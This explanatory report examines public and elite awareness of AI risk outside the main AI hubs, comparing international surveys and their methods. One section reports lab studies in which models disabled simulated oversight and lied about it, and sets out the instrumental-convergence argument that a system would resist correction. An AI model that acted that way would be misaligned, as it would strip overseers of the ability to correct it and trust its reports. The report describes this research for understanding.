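# Awareness of AI risk among publics and political elites outside the main AI hubs

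## What counts as awareness of AI risk

Awareness of AI risk, loosely defined, is the extent to which people know and care that artificial intelligence could do harm. General-purpose AI systems, which can write text, produce images and software, and carry out tasks on a computer, reached a mass public with ChatGPT in late 2022. A small number of companies build frontier AI, the most capable of these systems at a given time. Most of their staff work in a few AI hubs, above all the San Francisco Bay Area, where people have argued for years about whether the technology could end in disaster. Nearly everyone else, including most of the legislators who would have to act on the risk, lives outside the hubs and hears about this debate second-hand, if at all.

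Finding out what people outside the main AI hubs think about AI risk is hard, because one person can know about AI, fear it and still be politically indifferent to it.

### Awareness, concern and salience

A freelance translator in Manila who has used ChatGPT and reads about AI most weeks has *awareness*, meaning that she has heard or read about AI. She may also be aware of a particular risk, such as fraudsters cloning voices. Neither kind of awareness implies worry. *Concern* means expecting or fearing harm from AI, as stated in answer to a question. The translator shows concern if she tells an interviewer that she expects to lose a good part of her income to AI. Her fear would be reasonable enough. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, cites research in which demand for freelance translation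 fell sharply after ChatGPT came out.

Then the interviewer asks her to name the most important problem facing the Philippines. She says food prices and doesn't think of AI. *Salience* is how high a person or institution ranks AI risk against other problems, and hers is close to zero.

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of survey research mostly from North America and Europe, warns that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into how they act. For example, most people in North America and Europe do not expect AI to replace them at work in the next few years, yet people generally expect it to raise unemployment. Someone who is "worried about AI and jobs" may therefore fear for their own job or expect unemployment to rise across the country.

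The gap between concern and salience is very wide, at least in the United States, where pollsters have measured both. According to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, 64% of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years and 5% expect more. In July 2026 Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 American adults, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and let them answer in their own words. Fewer than 0.5% gave an answer that Gallup classified as "advancement of computers/technology", and that category had not passed 1% in any month since January. Some people who were thinking of AI presumably said "jobs" instead, but there can't have been many of them, because the category for unemployment and jobs stayed between 1% and 3% over the same months.

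Results worldwide look similar. For *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), Gallup asked people in 107 countries the same kind of open question during 2025. The median share across countries, which counts each country equally regardless of population, was 23% for the economy, 10% for work, 8% for politics and 7% for safety. Gallup sorted most answers into 12 broad categories, none of which is technology.

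Admittedly, this is a harsh test. It asks for a single national problem, so a person who thinks AI endangers the whole world might well name a problem specific to their country instead. The environment and climate change got only 3%, even after decades of campaigning. In the United States and Canada, a median of 16% named something outside the 12 categories, and a few of those answers may have been about AI.

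Politicians still have good reason to watch salience, meaning which problems voters name unprompted. George Gallup first asked Americans to name the country's top problem about 90 years ago. Gallup's *Economic Anxiety Is a Global Problem* reports that in 17 of 19 presidential elections since 1948, the party voters thought better at handling that problem won. A legislator who focuses on what voters bring up unprompted can ignore a great deal of unease about AI without losing support.

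### Near-term harms and catastrophic risk

Stanford HAI also reports that 52% of people across the countries in a global survey say products using AI make them nervous. The figure doesn't show what they are nervous about, so it may not measure awareness of AI risk.

*Near-term harms* are those that people already see or expect soon, such as job loss, fraud, deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people) and loss of privacy. Bengio and colleagues describe well-documented use of AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent, but add that nobody has good data on how common these are. Their evidence on jobs is more mixed. They cite national studies from the United States and Denmark that found no effect on total employment, but they also report falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

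*Catastrophic AI risk* is the risk that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. It differs from near-term harms mainly in size. A catastrophe could also come soon, and it need not involve a machine with aims of its own. In 2025, for example, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Still, the two kinds of harm call for different government responses, and people who fear one may never have considered the other. The translator in Manila fears for her income, but she may find the idea of AI ending humanity absurd or have no view on it.

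Experts disagree most about *loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. This scenario sounds like fiction, so the reasoning behind it takes a few steps to explain.

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. They adjust a system repeatedly until its outputs score well, but what it has learned to pursue may differ from what they intended. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that location, and its training scores had not revealed this.

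A wrong goal is more worrying in a more capable system. Whatever its goal, a capable system will usually get further if it keeps running, has more resources and avoids being corrected, so a system with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist the people trying to fix it. This theory, called instrumental convergence, doesn't assume that the system is malicious or conscious. Bengio and colleagues say that people would lose control in practice only if the system could undermine oversight, tended to do so, and was deployed where it had enough access for this to matter.

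Researchers have seen parts of this pattern in laboratories, where models told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, though the instruction itself encourages such behaviour. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 such studies and rated the evidence for eight properties that a system would need, including strategic deception and self-preservation. It rated six "weakly plausible". Evidence on whether systems can copy themselves to new machines was mixed, and evidence on whether they understand their own situation leaned slightly against. The overall rating was also "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. Three of the paper's six authors work at the Future of Life Institute,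 which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, so the modest rating is somewhat more credible. However, the studies cover only systems available up to mid-2025, which newer models have overtaken, and researchers cannot responsibly stage the most dangerous behaviour under real conditions.

Some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others hold that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. A member of the public who has heard of loss of control and dismisses it, as some experts do, is aware of the risk but unconcerned.

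### How the warnings left specialist circles

This argument reached the general news in May 2023. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that leading AI scientists in China had signed too. The organisers wanted to make the subject respectable, and said in their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs Top Academics*, that they hoped to open up discussion of AI's most severe risks. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle covered the story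 the same day in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Governments then took up the subject, starting that November with the first of a series of AI summits, at Bletchley Park in England. That summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*, whose advisory panel includes nominees from Kenya, Nigeria, Indonesia and Brazil as well as richer countries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers to assess four systemic risks, one of which is loss of control. By July 2026 loss of control had its own heading in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), and further warnings in September 2026 brought the subject to governments again. After the first headlines, almost all of this discussion took place between experts and officials, and voters could easily have missed it.

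### Who counts, and where the hubs end

This report covers three groups. The *public* means the adults a general opinion survey tries to reach. It excludes AI specialists, whose views differ sharply from the public's. Stanford HAI found that 73% of AI experts expected AI to have a good effect on how people do their jobs, against 23% of the American public. The *press* means news organisations that write or broadcast for a general audience, including state-owned ones. The *political elite* means legislators, ministers, senior officials and their close advisers. It excludes executives of AI companies, even those who often meet ministers.

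"Outside the hubs" refers to distance from the AI industry more than to nationality. The United States has the leading AI companies, but Washington and the American electorate count as outside. A member of Congress from Ohio, for example, does not work among those companies' engineers. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey of senior congressional staff, asked in April which issues would matter most to voters in that November's midterm elections. Given three choices each, 93% picked inflation and the cost of living, and 6% picked artificial intelligence or data centres. Their guess was roughly right. The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led the list in Gallup's findings, reported in late October in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). The same distinction applies in Britain. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, a secondary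 hub, but Parliament, a few miles away, counts as outside.

China also has AI hubs, with their own specialists in frontier risk. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a set of safety tests from a Beijing institute and the second version of a risk management framework that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote with Concordia AI, a consultancy. This report includes the Communist Party leadership and the Chinese public because they are outside those hubs, roughly as Congress and American voters are outside San Francisco's. China is also the most informative case for comparison because it is a one-party state with a large AI industry. Without it, there would be little hope of separating the effect of a political system from the effect of having companies to protect.

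### Income groups and political systems

The World Bank's classification is the usual way to sort countries by wealth. It places economies in four groups by gross national income per person, in US dollars. The table shows the thresholds between the groups, calculated on 2024 incomes, alongside Gallup's medians for the problems people named in 2025.

| Income group | National income per person | Economy, food or shelter | Work | Politics and government |
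|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | above $13,935 | 21% | 4% | 14% |
| Upper-middle | $4,496 to $13,935 | 31% | 10% | 7% |
| Lower-middle | $1,136 to $4,495 | 36% | 20% | 5% |
| Low | $1,135 or less | 38% | 13% | 5% |

In poorer countries, basic economic problems leave people with less attention for other issues, including AI risk, which many experts place in the future.

The income groups are rough, and the World Bank redraws them every July. The Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) explains that Jordan rose from lower-middle to upper-middle income largely because its statisticians found the economy was nearly 10% bigger than they had thought. Togo left the low-income group mainly because a census lowered its population. Viet Nam and the Philippines also moved up to upper-middle income, through growth, so our translator in the Philippines changed income group on 1 July 2026 without a rise in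 pay. A survey from 2025 may therefore put these countries in a different group from a survey taken now.

Political systems come in three broad types. In a *competitive democracy*, such as India, Brazil or Germany, opposition parties can win a national election and take office. In a *one-party state*, such as China or Viet Nam, a single party holds power and allows no rival to contest it. In a *mixed system*, several parties run, but the ruling party has advantages that make its defeat unlikely. Singapore, where one party has governed since independence, is a common example, though people disagree about how to classify it.

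Wealth and political system overlap, which makes national differences hard to explain. Gallup found people in high-income countries nearly three times as likely as those in low-income ones to name politics as the main problem, and offered two reasons: prosperous people expect more of their governments, and people in richer countries are usually freer to complain. Differences in answers about AI could be explained in the same two ways. Countries that break the pattern are useful for separating the effects of wealth and political system. Examples are India, a competitive democracy with a low average income, and Singapore, which is rich and has never changed its ruling party.

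## Why surveys of many countries disagree

In September 2026 two American polling organisations published surveys of how people feel about AI, each covering 37 countries, and the results look contradictory. The Pew Research Center published its findings on 17 September in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026). A median of 37% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI and 41% felt both equally, according to *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026). Five days later, Gallup reported in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) that optimism outweighed concern. More adults expressed positive feelings than negative ones in 34 countries, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026).

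Pew's headline gives a median share and Gallup's gives a count of countries, but counting countries in Pew's data doesn't bring its result any closer to Gallup's. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025) gives country-by-country answers from the previous year, when people who were mainly concerned outnumbered those who were mainly excited in 23 of 25 countries. The exceptions were South Korea and Israel. So the disagreement is real, and its most likely cause is how the two organisations ran their surveys.

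### The two designs compared

| | Pew | Gallup |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 37, all high- or middle-income | The first 37 of about 140 |
| Dates | February to June 2026 | 2026 |
| Interviews | Telephone, face to face and online | Normally telephone or face to face |
| Question | One choice between excitement and concern | Separate yes/no questions about several feelings |
| Middle answer | "Equally concerned and excited" | None, but people can say yes to opposite feelings |
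| People who had never heard of AI | Answered anyway | Skipped the question |

The surveys cover sets of countries that only partly overlap. Pew Research Center's *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally*, which draws on the same spring survey, lists 37 places, including Germany and France but not mainland China. Gallup's 37 are an early batch from a much larger project. Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist who wrote up the results, said in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) that he had not yet seen figures for Germany or France, and that several other Western countries ranked near the top for worry. Gallup's tally may look less positive once the larger European countries are added.

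Press accounts of Pew's survey give different dates and sample sizes, probably because Pew surveyed Americans separately and more than once. Interviews abroad ran from 8 February to 13 May (Pew Research Center, *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S*, 2026). The American figures on AI come from 3,488 adults surveyed between 22 and 28 June (Pew Research Center, 2026), and those on President Trump come from 3,507 adults surveyed in late March. The News International gives a total of more than 50,000 respondents, which is plausible because Pew interviewed 28,333 people in 24 countries outside the United States the year before (Pew Research Center, *How People Around the World View AI*, 2025).

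Interviewing methods probably explain little of the disagreement. Gallup, one of three firms that directed Pew's interviews, normally conducts its own World Poll by telephone or face to face.

The questions differ much more. Pew asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel", and people could answer more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

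Gallup considered asking people whether AI made them feel more hopeful or more worried about the future. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, by Lau and Nugroho, describes trial interviews in late 2025 with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, many of whom wouldn't choose. One woman in India said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A South African called ChatGPT the 15th employee of his company and also feared that it would kill people. Gallup therefore replaced the question with separate ones about whether AI made people feel happy, sad, worried and so on. Gallup's partner in the project, Microsoft, sells AI products, but the trial interviews are a reasonable justification for the change.

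Pew and Gallup also described AI differently to respondents. In 2025 Pew described it as technology designed to learn human tasks, such as recognising speech or pictures. Gallup tried a similarly abstract definition and found that it confused people, most of whom took "AI" to mean chatbots anyway. Its final version describes common uses, such as writing text and answering questions, and names tools that people in each country are likely to know. Someone who likes ChatGPT but dislikes the thought of AI spreading through daily life could give Gallup a positive answer and Pew a negative one without contradicting themselves.

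### An example with 100 invented people

Suppose that 60 people in a sample of 100 have heard of AI, and that all 100 answer a question like Pew's.

| Answer | Heard of AI | Not heard of AI | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| More excited | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| More concerned | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| Both equally | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| No answer | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Concern beats excitement by two to one, and a newspaper would say that the country is worried about AI.

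If the survey had no middle answer, the 42 people who chose it would have to pick a side. Suppose that of the 30 who have heard of AI, 20 lean towards excitement and 10 towards concern, and that of the 12 who have not heard of it, 3 lean towards excitement and 9 towards concern. The totals would then be 41 excited and 55 concerned, so concerned people would still outnumber excited people, but by a smaller margin.

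If we then leave out everyone who has not heard of AI, 60 people remain, of whom 34 (57%) are excited and 26 (43%) are concerned. The newspaper can now say that most people who have heard of AI are excited by it, although nobody in the sample has changed their mind.

Gallup's yes/no questions can have a similar effect. The 30 people with evenly mixed feelings say yes to both a positive and a negative feeling, so they add equally to both totals. If 8 of the 16 mainly concerned people also report a positive feeling, and only 2 of the 14 mainly excited people also report worry, then 52 of the 60 report a positive feeling and 48 a negative one. Pew's question records which feeling is stronger, while yes/no questions count a mild pleasure the same as a serious fear.

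These numbers were chosen to produce the reversal. If the people who had never heard of AI had mostly declined to answer, leaving them out would have changed very little.

Leaving out people who were unaware of AI also can't explain much of the gap between Pew and Gallup. Gault reports that a median of 81% of people in Gallup's countries were aware of AI, so Gallup typically skipped about a fifth of its sample. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports that in its 2025 survey, a median of 34% were mainly concerned and 16% mainly excited. Even if everyone Gallup would have skipped were mainly concerned, removing them from Pew's results would lower concern only to about 19% of those who remained, roughly level with excitement at 20%. Their answers would be much more mixed than that, so most of the gap presumably comes from differences between the questions.

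### Who is missing from online panels

Ipsos, a French polling company, also asks about good and bad feelings separately. For its AI Monitor, Ipsos (2026) surveyed 23,532 people online in 32 countries in March and April. On average, 51% said that products and services using AI made them excited and 50% said nervous, and Ipsos notes that these were often the same people. Excitement was more common than nervousness in 17 of the 32 countries. This result falls between Pew's and Gallup's, though some of the leads are only two or three points and the margin of error is about five points in the smaller samples.

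Online surveys miss few people in countries where nearly everyone is online. Elsewhere, their samples lean towards city dwellers and people with more education and money. Ipsos says that its samples in 15 of the 32 countries it surveyed, including India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, reflect the more "connected" part of the population. Weighting cannot fully correct this. A pollster with too few villagers can count each one several times, but villagers who joined an online panel may not think like their neighbours who have never used the internet.

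Excitement led in 13 of those 15 countries, but in only 4 of the 17 where Ipsos considers its samples representative of adults under 75. Sampling probably exaggerates this contrast, because Pew found in 2025 that people who use the internet less often, and people with less education, were more likely to be mainly concerned. It would be wrong to attribute all of it to sampling, though, because most of the 15 are middle-income countries, and Lippert also reports that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries.

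An online survey that Ipsos (2026) conducted for Google in the autumn of 2025 gives some idea of how large the effect could be. Google reported that 33% of Americans and 69% of Indians were more excited about AI's possibilities than concerned about its risks. A few months earlier, Pew had found 10% of Americans and 16% of Indians mainly excited. Lack of internet access can't explain much of the 23-point difference in the United States, so wording or the type of panel must account for most of it. In India the difference was 53 points. The extra 30 points are probably due in good part to the online survey missing people like those in Pew's Indian sample who had never heard of AI, though Google also has an interest in good news about the technology.

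### Medians, missing answers and translation

A single median hides much of what even a well-run survey finds. In Pew's 2025 survey, the median share of people who were mainly concerned about AI was 34%, which was the Dutch figure, with 12 countries above it and 12 below. Each country counted equally, so India had no more weight than Hungary. The median also depends heavily on which countries are included. It was 26% across the nine Asian, Middle Eastern and African countries, and 39% across the other 16, which were all in Europe or the Americas except Australia.

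It is risky to read a trend into the medians when the set of countries changes. Pew's median share of adults who are mainly concerned about AI rose from 34% in 2025 to 37% in 2026, but Pew also added 12 places between the two surveys, all in Asia, Latin America, Africa or the Middle East. Pew does report growing concern in some countries, but measuring that growth requires comparing the same countries in both years.

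Missing answers also make countries harder to compare. In 2025, 26% of Indian respondents did not answer Pew's question about their feelings on AI, against 1% of Americans. Pew includes these people in its percentages and so reports that 19% of Indians were mainly concerned. Among Indians who answered, the share was 26%. Both figures are correct, but a reader comparing India with the United States should know which one is being used.

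Some people who do answer may have no real opinion. In Kenya, 49% told Pew that they had heard or read nothing at all about AI, but only 10% did not say how they felt about it. So at least 39% of the sample expressed a feeling about something the interviewer had only just described to them. Many may have said "equally concerned and excited", the most popular answer in Kenya, because it sounds reasonable and commits them to nothing. It is also a safe answer for people in authoritarian states who would rather keep their opinions to themselves. Gallup avoids the problem by skipping people who are unaware of AI, but its results then describe only part of the population. Chalfant, for example, reports that in 25 countries most adults who are aware of AI expect it to improve their daily lives.

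Translation adds errors that don't show up in a table of results. "Excited" is hard to translate into many languages. The obvious German equivalent, *aufgeregt*, can also mean nervous, so a careless translator could turn Pew's opposites, "excited" and "concerned", into near-synonyms. In French, *concerné* means affected or involved rather than worried. Professional pollsters catch mistakes this crude, but one language's ordinary word for worry may still be stronger than another's, and that alone could produce a difference of a few points between countries.

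People in different countries may also differ in how readily they agree with a statement. Ipsos asks people whether they agree that AI products make them nervous and, separately, excited. Indians were well above average on both, at 63% and 79%, while the Japanese were below average on both, at 31% and 47%. Indians may have stronger feelings about AI, or they may be more inclined to say yes to a pollster. Pew's question avoids this problem because it doesn't ask people to agree with a statement.

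### Five American surveys

Wording may matter less within a single country. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys from that year. Roser included only surveys that recruited people at random, and left out online panels that anyone can join. To show how misleading such panels can be, he cites one poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to people it had recruited at random, 3% agreed.

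All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, but the levels varied widely. In Pew's, 52% of Americans were mainly concerned, 9% were mainly excited and 37% chose the middle answer. Quinnipiac University, which polled by telephone in March, found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm. The negative shares are close, but Quinnipiac's positive share is nearly four times Pew's. Perhaps Americans with mixed feelings mostly lean positive when they have to choose, like the invented respondents above who had heard of AI. This is only a guess, because the questions differ in other ways too.

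Roser's result is good evidence about the United States, but it may not hold elsewhere. Americans were so negative in Pew's survey that hardly any change of wording could have made the balance positive. Switching from Pew's question to Quinnipiac's reduced the negative lead by 22 points, from 43 to 21. In Pew's 2025 survey, concern led in 23 of 25 countries, but in 13 of them it led by less than 22 points. A shift of the same size would have turned those 13 positive, raising the number of positive countries from 2 to 15. In India, where concern led by three points, a far smaller shift would have been enough.

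The United States is also easy to survey on this subject, because pollsters need few translations and only 5% of Americans told Pew in 2025 that they had heard nothing about AI. Gault names the United States, Egypt and Palestine as the only places where Gallup found more negative feeling than positive. Pew and Gallup therefore agree about Americans, and comparing American surveys can't explain much about why the two pollsters disagree about almost everyone else.

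Comparing countries within one survey is safer than comparing percentages from different surveys. Canada and the United States, for example, were unusually worried in all three surveys. But rankings can also differ between surveys. Brazil and Italy were among the most concerned countries in Pew's 2025 survey but below average for nervousness in Ipsos's. Brazil's lower ranking in the Ipsos survey might be due to a sample of better-connected people. Italy's is harder to explain, since Ipsos considers its Italian sample representative.

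## How aware and how worried people are in different countries

Australians were the most worried people in Pew's 2026 survey. According to АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of the results, 53% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Americans and Brazilians followed at 52%, and Canadians at 50%. Mainly excited people outnumbered mainly concerned ones only in Israel, Ghana, Nigeria, South Korea and Bangladesh. Even in these five countries, excited people were a minority, with the highest share in Israel, at 29%. In Bangladesh the share was 10%, so at least 80% of Bangladeshis must have had evenly mixed feelings or given no answer.

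The table shows where 17 countries stood a year earlier. The first three columns of figures come from Pew Research Center. The last comes from *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* by GlobeScan, an international polling company, which asked people online in July and August 2025 how serious a global problem they considered "the dangers of artificial intelligence". That column gives the share of Gen Z respondents, roughly those born since the late 1990s, who chose "very serious". GlobeScan did not survey Greece or Israel.

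| Country | Heard or read a lot about AI | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | Gen Z: dangers "very serious" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 47% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Italy | 45% | 50% | 12% | 13% |
| Australia | 44% | 49% | 13% | 34% |
| Brazil | 22% | 48% | 10% | 23% |
| Greece | 34% | 47% | 10% | – |
| Canada | 41% | 45% | 9% | 27% |
| United Kingdom | 41% | 39% | 13% | 30% |
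| France | 52% | 35% | 15% | 18% |
| Indonesia | 18% | 32% | 14% | 39% |
| Kenya | 12% | 31% | 17% | 34% |
| South Africa | 30% | 30% | 18% | 39% |
| Germany | 51% | 29% | 17% | 24% |
| Japan | 53% | 28% | 16% | 12% |
| Nigeria | 17% | 24% | 20% | 28% |
| Israel | 36% | 21% | 29% | – |
| India | 14% | 19% | 16% | 40% |
| South Korea | 21% | 16% | 22% | 21% |

### Who has heard about AI

People in richer countries have generally heard more about AI. In Pew's survey of 25 countries, the correlation between GDP per person and the share of adults who had heard or read a lot about AI was 0.81 (the maximum is 1). In the United States, where GDP per person is about $86,000, 47% had heard a lot, compared with 12% in Kenya, where it is about $2,200. Kenya and India were the only countries where fewer than half had heard at least a little. South Korea is the exception to the pattern, a rich country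 where only 21% had heard a lot.

Lippert reports that awareness had grown by the 2026 survey. According to АПН, more than half of adults in Japan, Germany, France, Australia, Singapore, Sweden, the Netherlands, Britain and Italy had heard a lot about AI by that year. Britain had been at 41% the year before. Hungary rose from 38% to 49%. The American figure hardly moved, from 47% to 48%, so living in the country that builds most frontier AI doesn't seem to make people more aware of it. Respondents judged for themselves what counted as "a lot", and someone can hear a lot about AI from chatbot adverts without ever coming across a warning.

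Awareness is also only weakly related to worry. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed in 2025, the correlation between the share of people who had heard a lot about AI and the share who were mainly concerned about it works out at about 0.36. Japan and Germany were among the most aware countries but were less concerned than most, while Brazil was less aware and more concerned than most.

Within countries, the relationship tends to be reversed. Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* reports that in many countries, people who have heard a lot about AI are more likely than others to be mainly excited about it. Among South Koreans, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Both findings can be true because a country can have many well-informed people and many worried people without them being the same people. The Pew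 result doesn't show that information reduces worry, since people who like AI presumably read more about it.

### Nervous and excited at once

Many people are both excited and nervous about AI, and Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that this is becoming more common.

In some countries, many people are both excited and nervous about AI. In India, 79% said they were excited and 63% said they were nervous, so at least 42% must have said both. The same calculation can't show an overlap in Japan, where both shares were below 50%. In Pew's 2025 survey, "equally concerned and excited" was the most common answer in 15 of 25 countries, and 61% of South Koreans chose it. Folha de S.Paulo's *Sete a cada dez pessoas estão otimistas com IA* (2026) reports that on average 72% of Gallup's respondents said AI made them curious, and people can be curious and worried at the same time.

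India shows how misleading a single survey figure can be. Only 19% of Indians told Pew they were mainly concerned about AI, the second-lowest share in the table. Yet Indians were well above average for nervousness in the Ipsos survey, and 40% of young Indians in GlobeScan's survey called the dangers of AI very serious, level with young Americans at the top of the ranking. Part of the difference comes from the samples, because GlobeScan reached Indians online and Ipsos's Indian sample is urban, while Pew's is broader. But much of it is probably because better-connected Indians are worried about AI and even more excited by it, so Pew's question doesn't capture their worry.

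Italy shows the opposite pattern. Half of Italians were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 13% of young Italians called the dangers very serious. Age may explain some of this, because young people are less concerned than old people in most countries. The questions also differ, since a person can find AI more worrying than exciting without thinking it a very serious problem for the world, especially compared with war or climate change.

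GlobeScan's figures for individual countries are rough. It surveyed 31,960 people in 33 markets, an average of fewer than 1,000 in each, and Gen Z makes up only part of every sample, so a national figure for Gen Z could easily be off by five points or more. The gap between the United States at 40% and Kenya at 34% may be due to chance, but the gap between the United States and China, where 13% said "very serious", is far too large for that. GlobeScan emphasizes the contrast with China, though young people in Japan and Thailand gave that answer even less often, so China is not unusual in Asia on this question.

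### Whether worry is growing

The longest national series comes from the United States. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, the share of Americans who were mainly concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023, dipped slightly, and was 52% again in June 2026. Nearly all of the increase therefore came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was new. The share who were mainly excited fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026.

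Ipsos found the same pattern across many countries, with attitudes moving suddenly between its 2022 and 2023 surveys and changing little since. This is surprising, given how much more capable AI systems have become. Most people may have formed an opinion of AI when they first noticed it and seen no reason to revise it. Or the general questions may be too broad to detect a change, since more specific worries have kept growing in the United States. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

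Elsewhere, АПН's figures for 2026 can be set against Pew's for the same countries in 2025.

| Country | More concerned than excited, 2025 | 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 45% | 50% | +5 |
| Australia | 49% | 53% | +4 |
| Brazil | 48% | 52% | +4 |
| United States | 50% | 52% | +2 |

These changes are small. Pew interviews roughly 1,200 people in each country outside the United States, and two samples of that size can differ by four or five points through chance alone. These four countries also have the highest figures in 2026. Countries at the top of a list are more likely than others to have had a sample that overstated their figure by chance, so they tend to look as if they have risen.

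The evidence for Australia is better. The Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, has asked Australians whether the potential risks of AI to society outweigh the potential benefits. Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) reports that 52% said so in 2024, 64% in March 2026 and 65% in November 2026. The 12-point rise over about two years is much too large to be chance, and a second pollster also found a rise using a different question. Australia is therefore the clearest case of worry continuing to grow after the shock of 2023, although the growth seems to have slowed during 2026.

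In other countries, worry has held steady or fallen. In Nigeria, 24% of people were concerned and 20% were excited in 2025, but a year later excitement had risen to 25% and exceeded concern. The share of people who were excited barely changed in Israel and South Korea. Concern in South Korea was still lower than excitement, so it cannot have risen above 21%. Italy tied with the United States as the most concerned country in 2025 but was not among the top four in 2026, so concern there has probably levelled off or fallen. In Singapore, 58% said they were anxious about AI in both the 2025 and 2026 Ipsos surveys, according to ISCA, the country's institute of chartered accountants.

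The evidence from Brazil is mixed. Pew's figure rose slightly, but the Brazilian pollster Datafolha found that fear of losing one's job to AI had fallen among Brazilians who know about the technology. *Pesquisa mostra queda no medo da IA* (2026), from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik Brasil, adds that more Brazilians were using chatbots at work and that most still rejected automated decisions. Both polls can be right, because Datafolha's result concerns one fear among people who know about AI, and Pew found in 2025 that 30% of Brazilians had heard nothing about it.

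### Differences within countries

People in the same country differ widely in how much they worry about AI. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) used data on about 42,000 adults from the International Social Survey Programme, in which research institutes put the same questions to their own countries' populations. The questions covered AI taking over jobs, riding in a driverless car and having an operation performed by a robot. Differences between the 29 countries accounted for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in answers, and the rest was between people in the same country.

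National percentages can differ widely even when nationality accounts for such a small share of the variation. In statistical models of this type, the share is usually V / (V + 3.29), where V is the variance between countries in the log-odds of worry (the logarithm of the ratio of worried people to everyone else) and 3.29 is a fixed allowance for differences between individuals. A share of 6% means that V is about 0.21. If 60% of people are worried in the average country, as they were about jobs, the figure is about 49% in a country one standard deviation below average and about 70% in a country one standard deviation above. A pollster can therefore predict national percentages fairly well from nationality and still do badly at guessing what any one person thinks.

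Age often divides people more than nationality does. In 18 of the 25 countries Pew Research Center surveyed in 2025, adults aged 50 and over were more likely than those under 35 to be mainly concerned about AI. In Greece the shares were 59% and 18%. That 41-point gap is wider than the 34-point gap between the most and least concerned countries in the survey. If anything, Pew's figures understate the age difference, because older people in many countries were less likely to answer, and Pew includes people who didn't answer when it calculates percentages.

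Younger adults were also far more likely to have heard a lot about AI. In South Korea, 52% of adults under 35 had, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over, which partly explains why the national figure is so low. In Japan, the shares were 77% and 39%.

Women worry more than men in many countries. Pew found that 47% of women and 32% of men in the United Kingdom were mainly concerned about AI. In about half of the countries, men were more likely than women to have heard a lot about AI. The gap was especially wide in Hungary, at 49% of men and 27% of women. Education and internet use matter too. In Greece, 20% of people who were online "almost constantly" were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of those who went online less often. This partly reflects the age gap, since Greeks who are almost constantly online are presumably young.

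The recent trend suggests that worry will not fade as older, less connected people get used to AI or die. Older people are still the more worried, АПН reports, but the growth in worry over the past few years has come from the young, most visibly in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia. Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* describes the same rise in the United States, where the age gap was already small in 2025, along with a fall in young people's excitement. Because overall worry among Americans has hardly changed since 2023, it has presumably levelled off or eased among older Americans.

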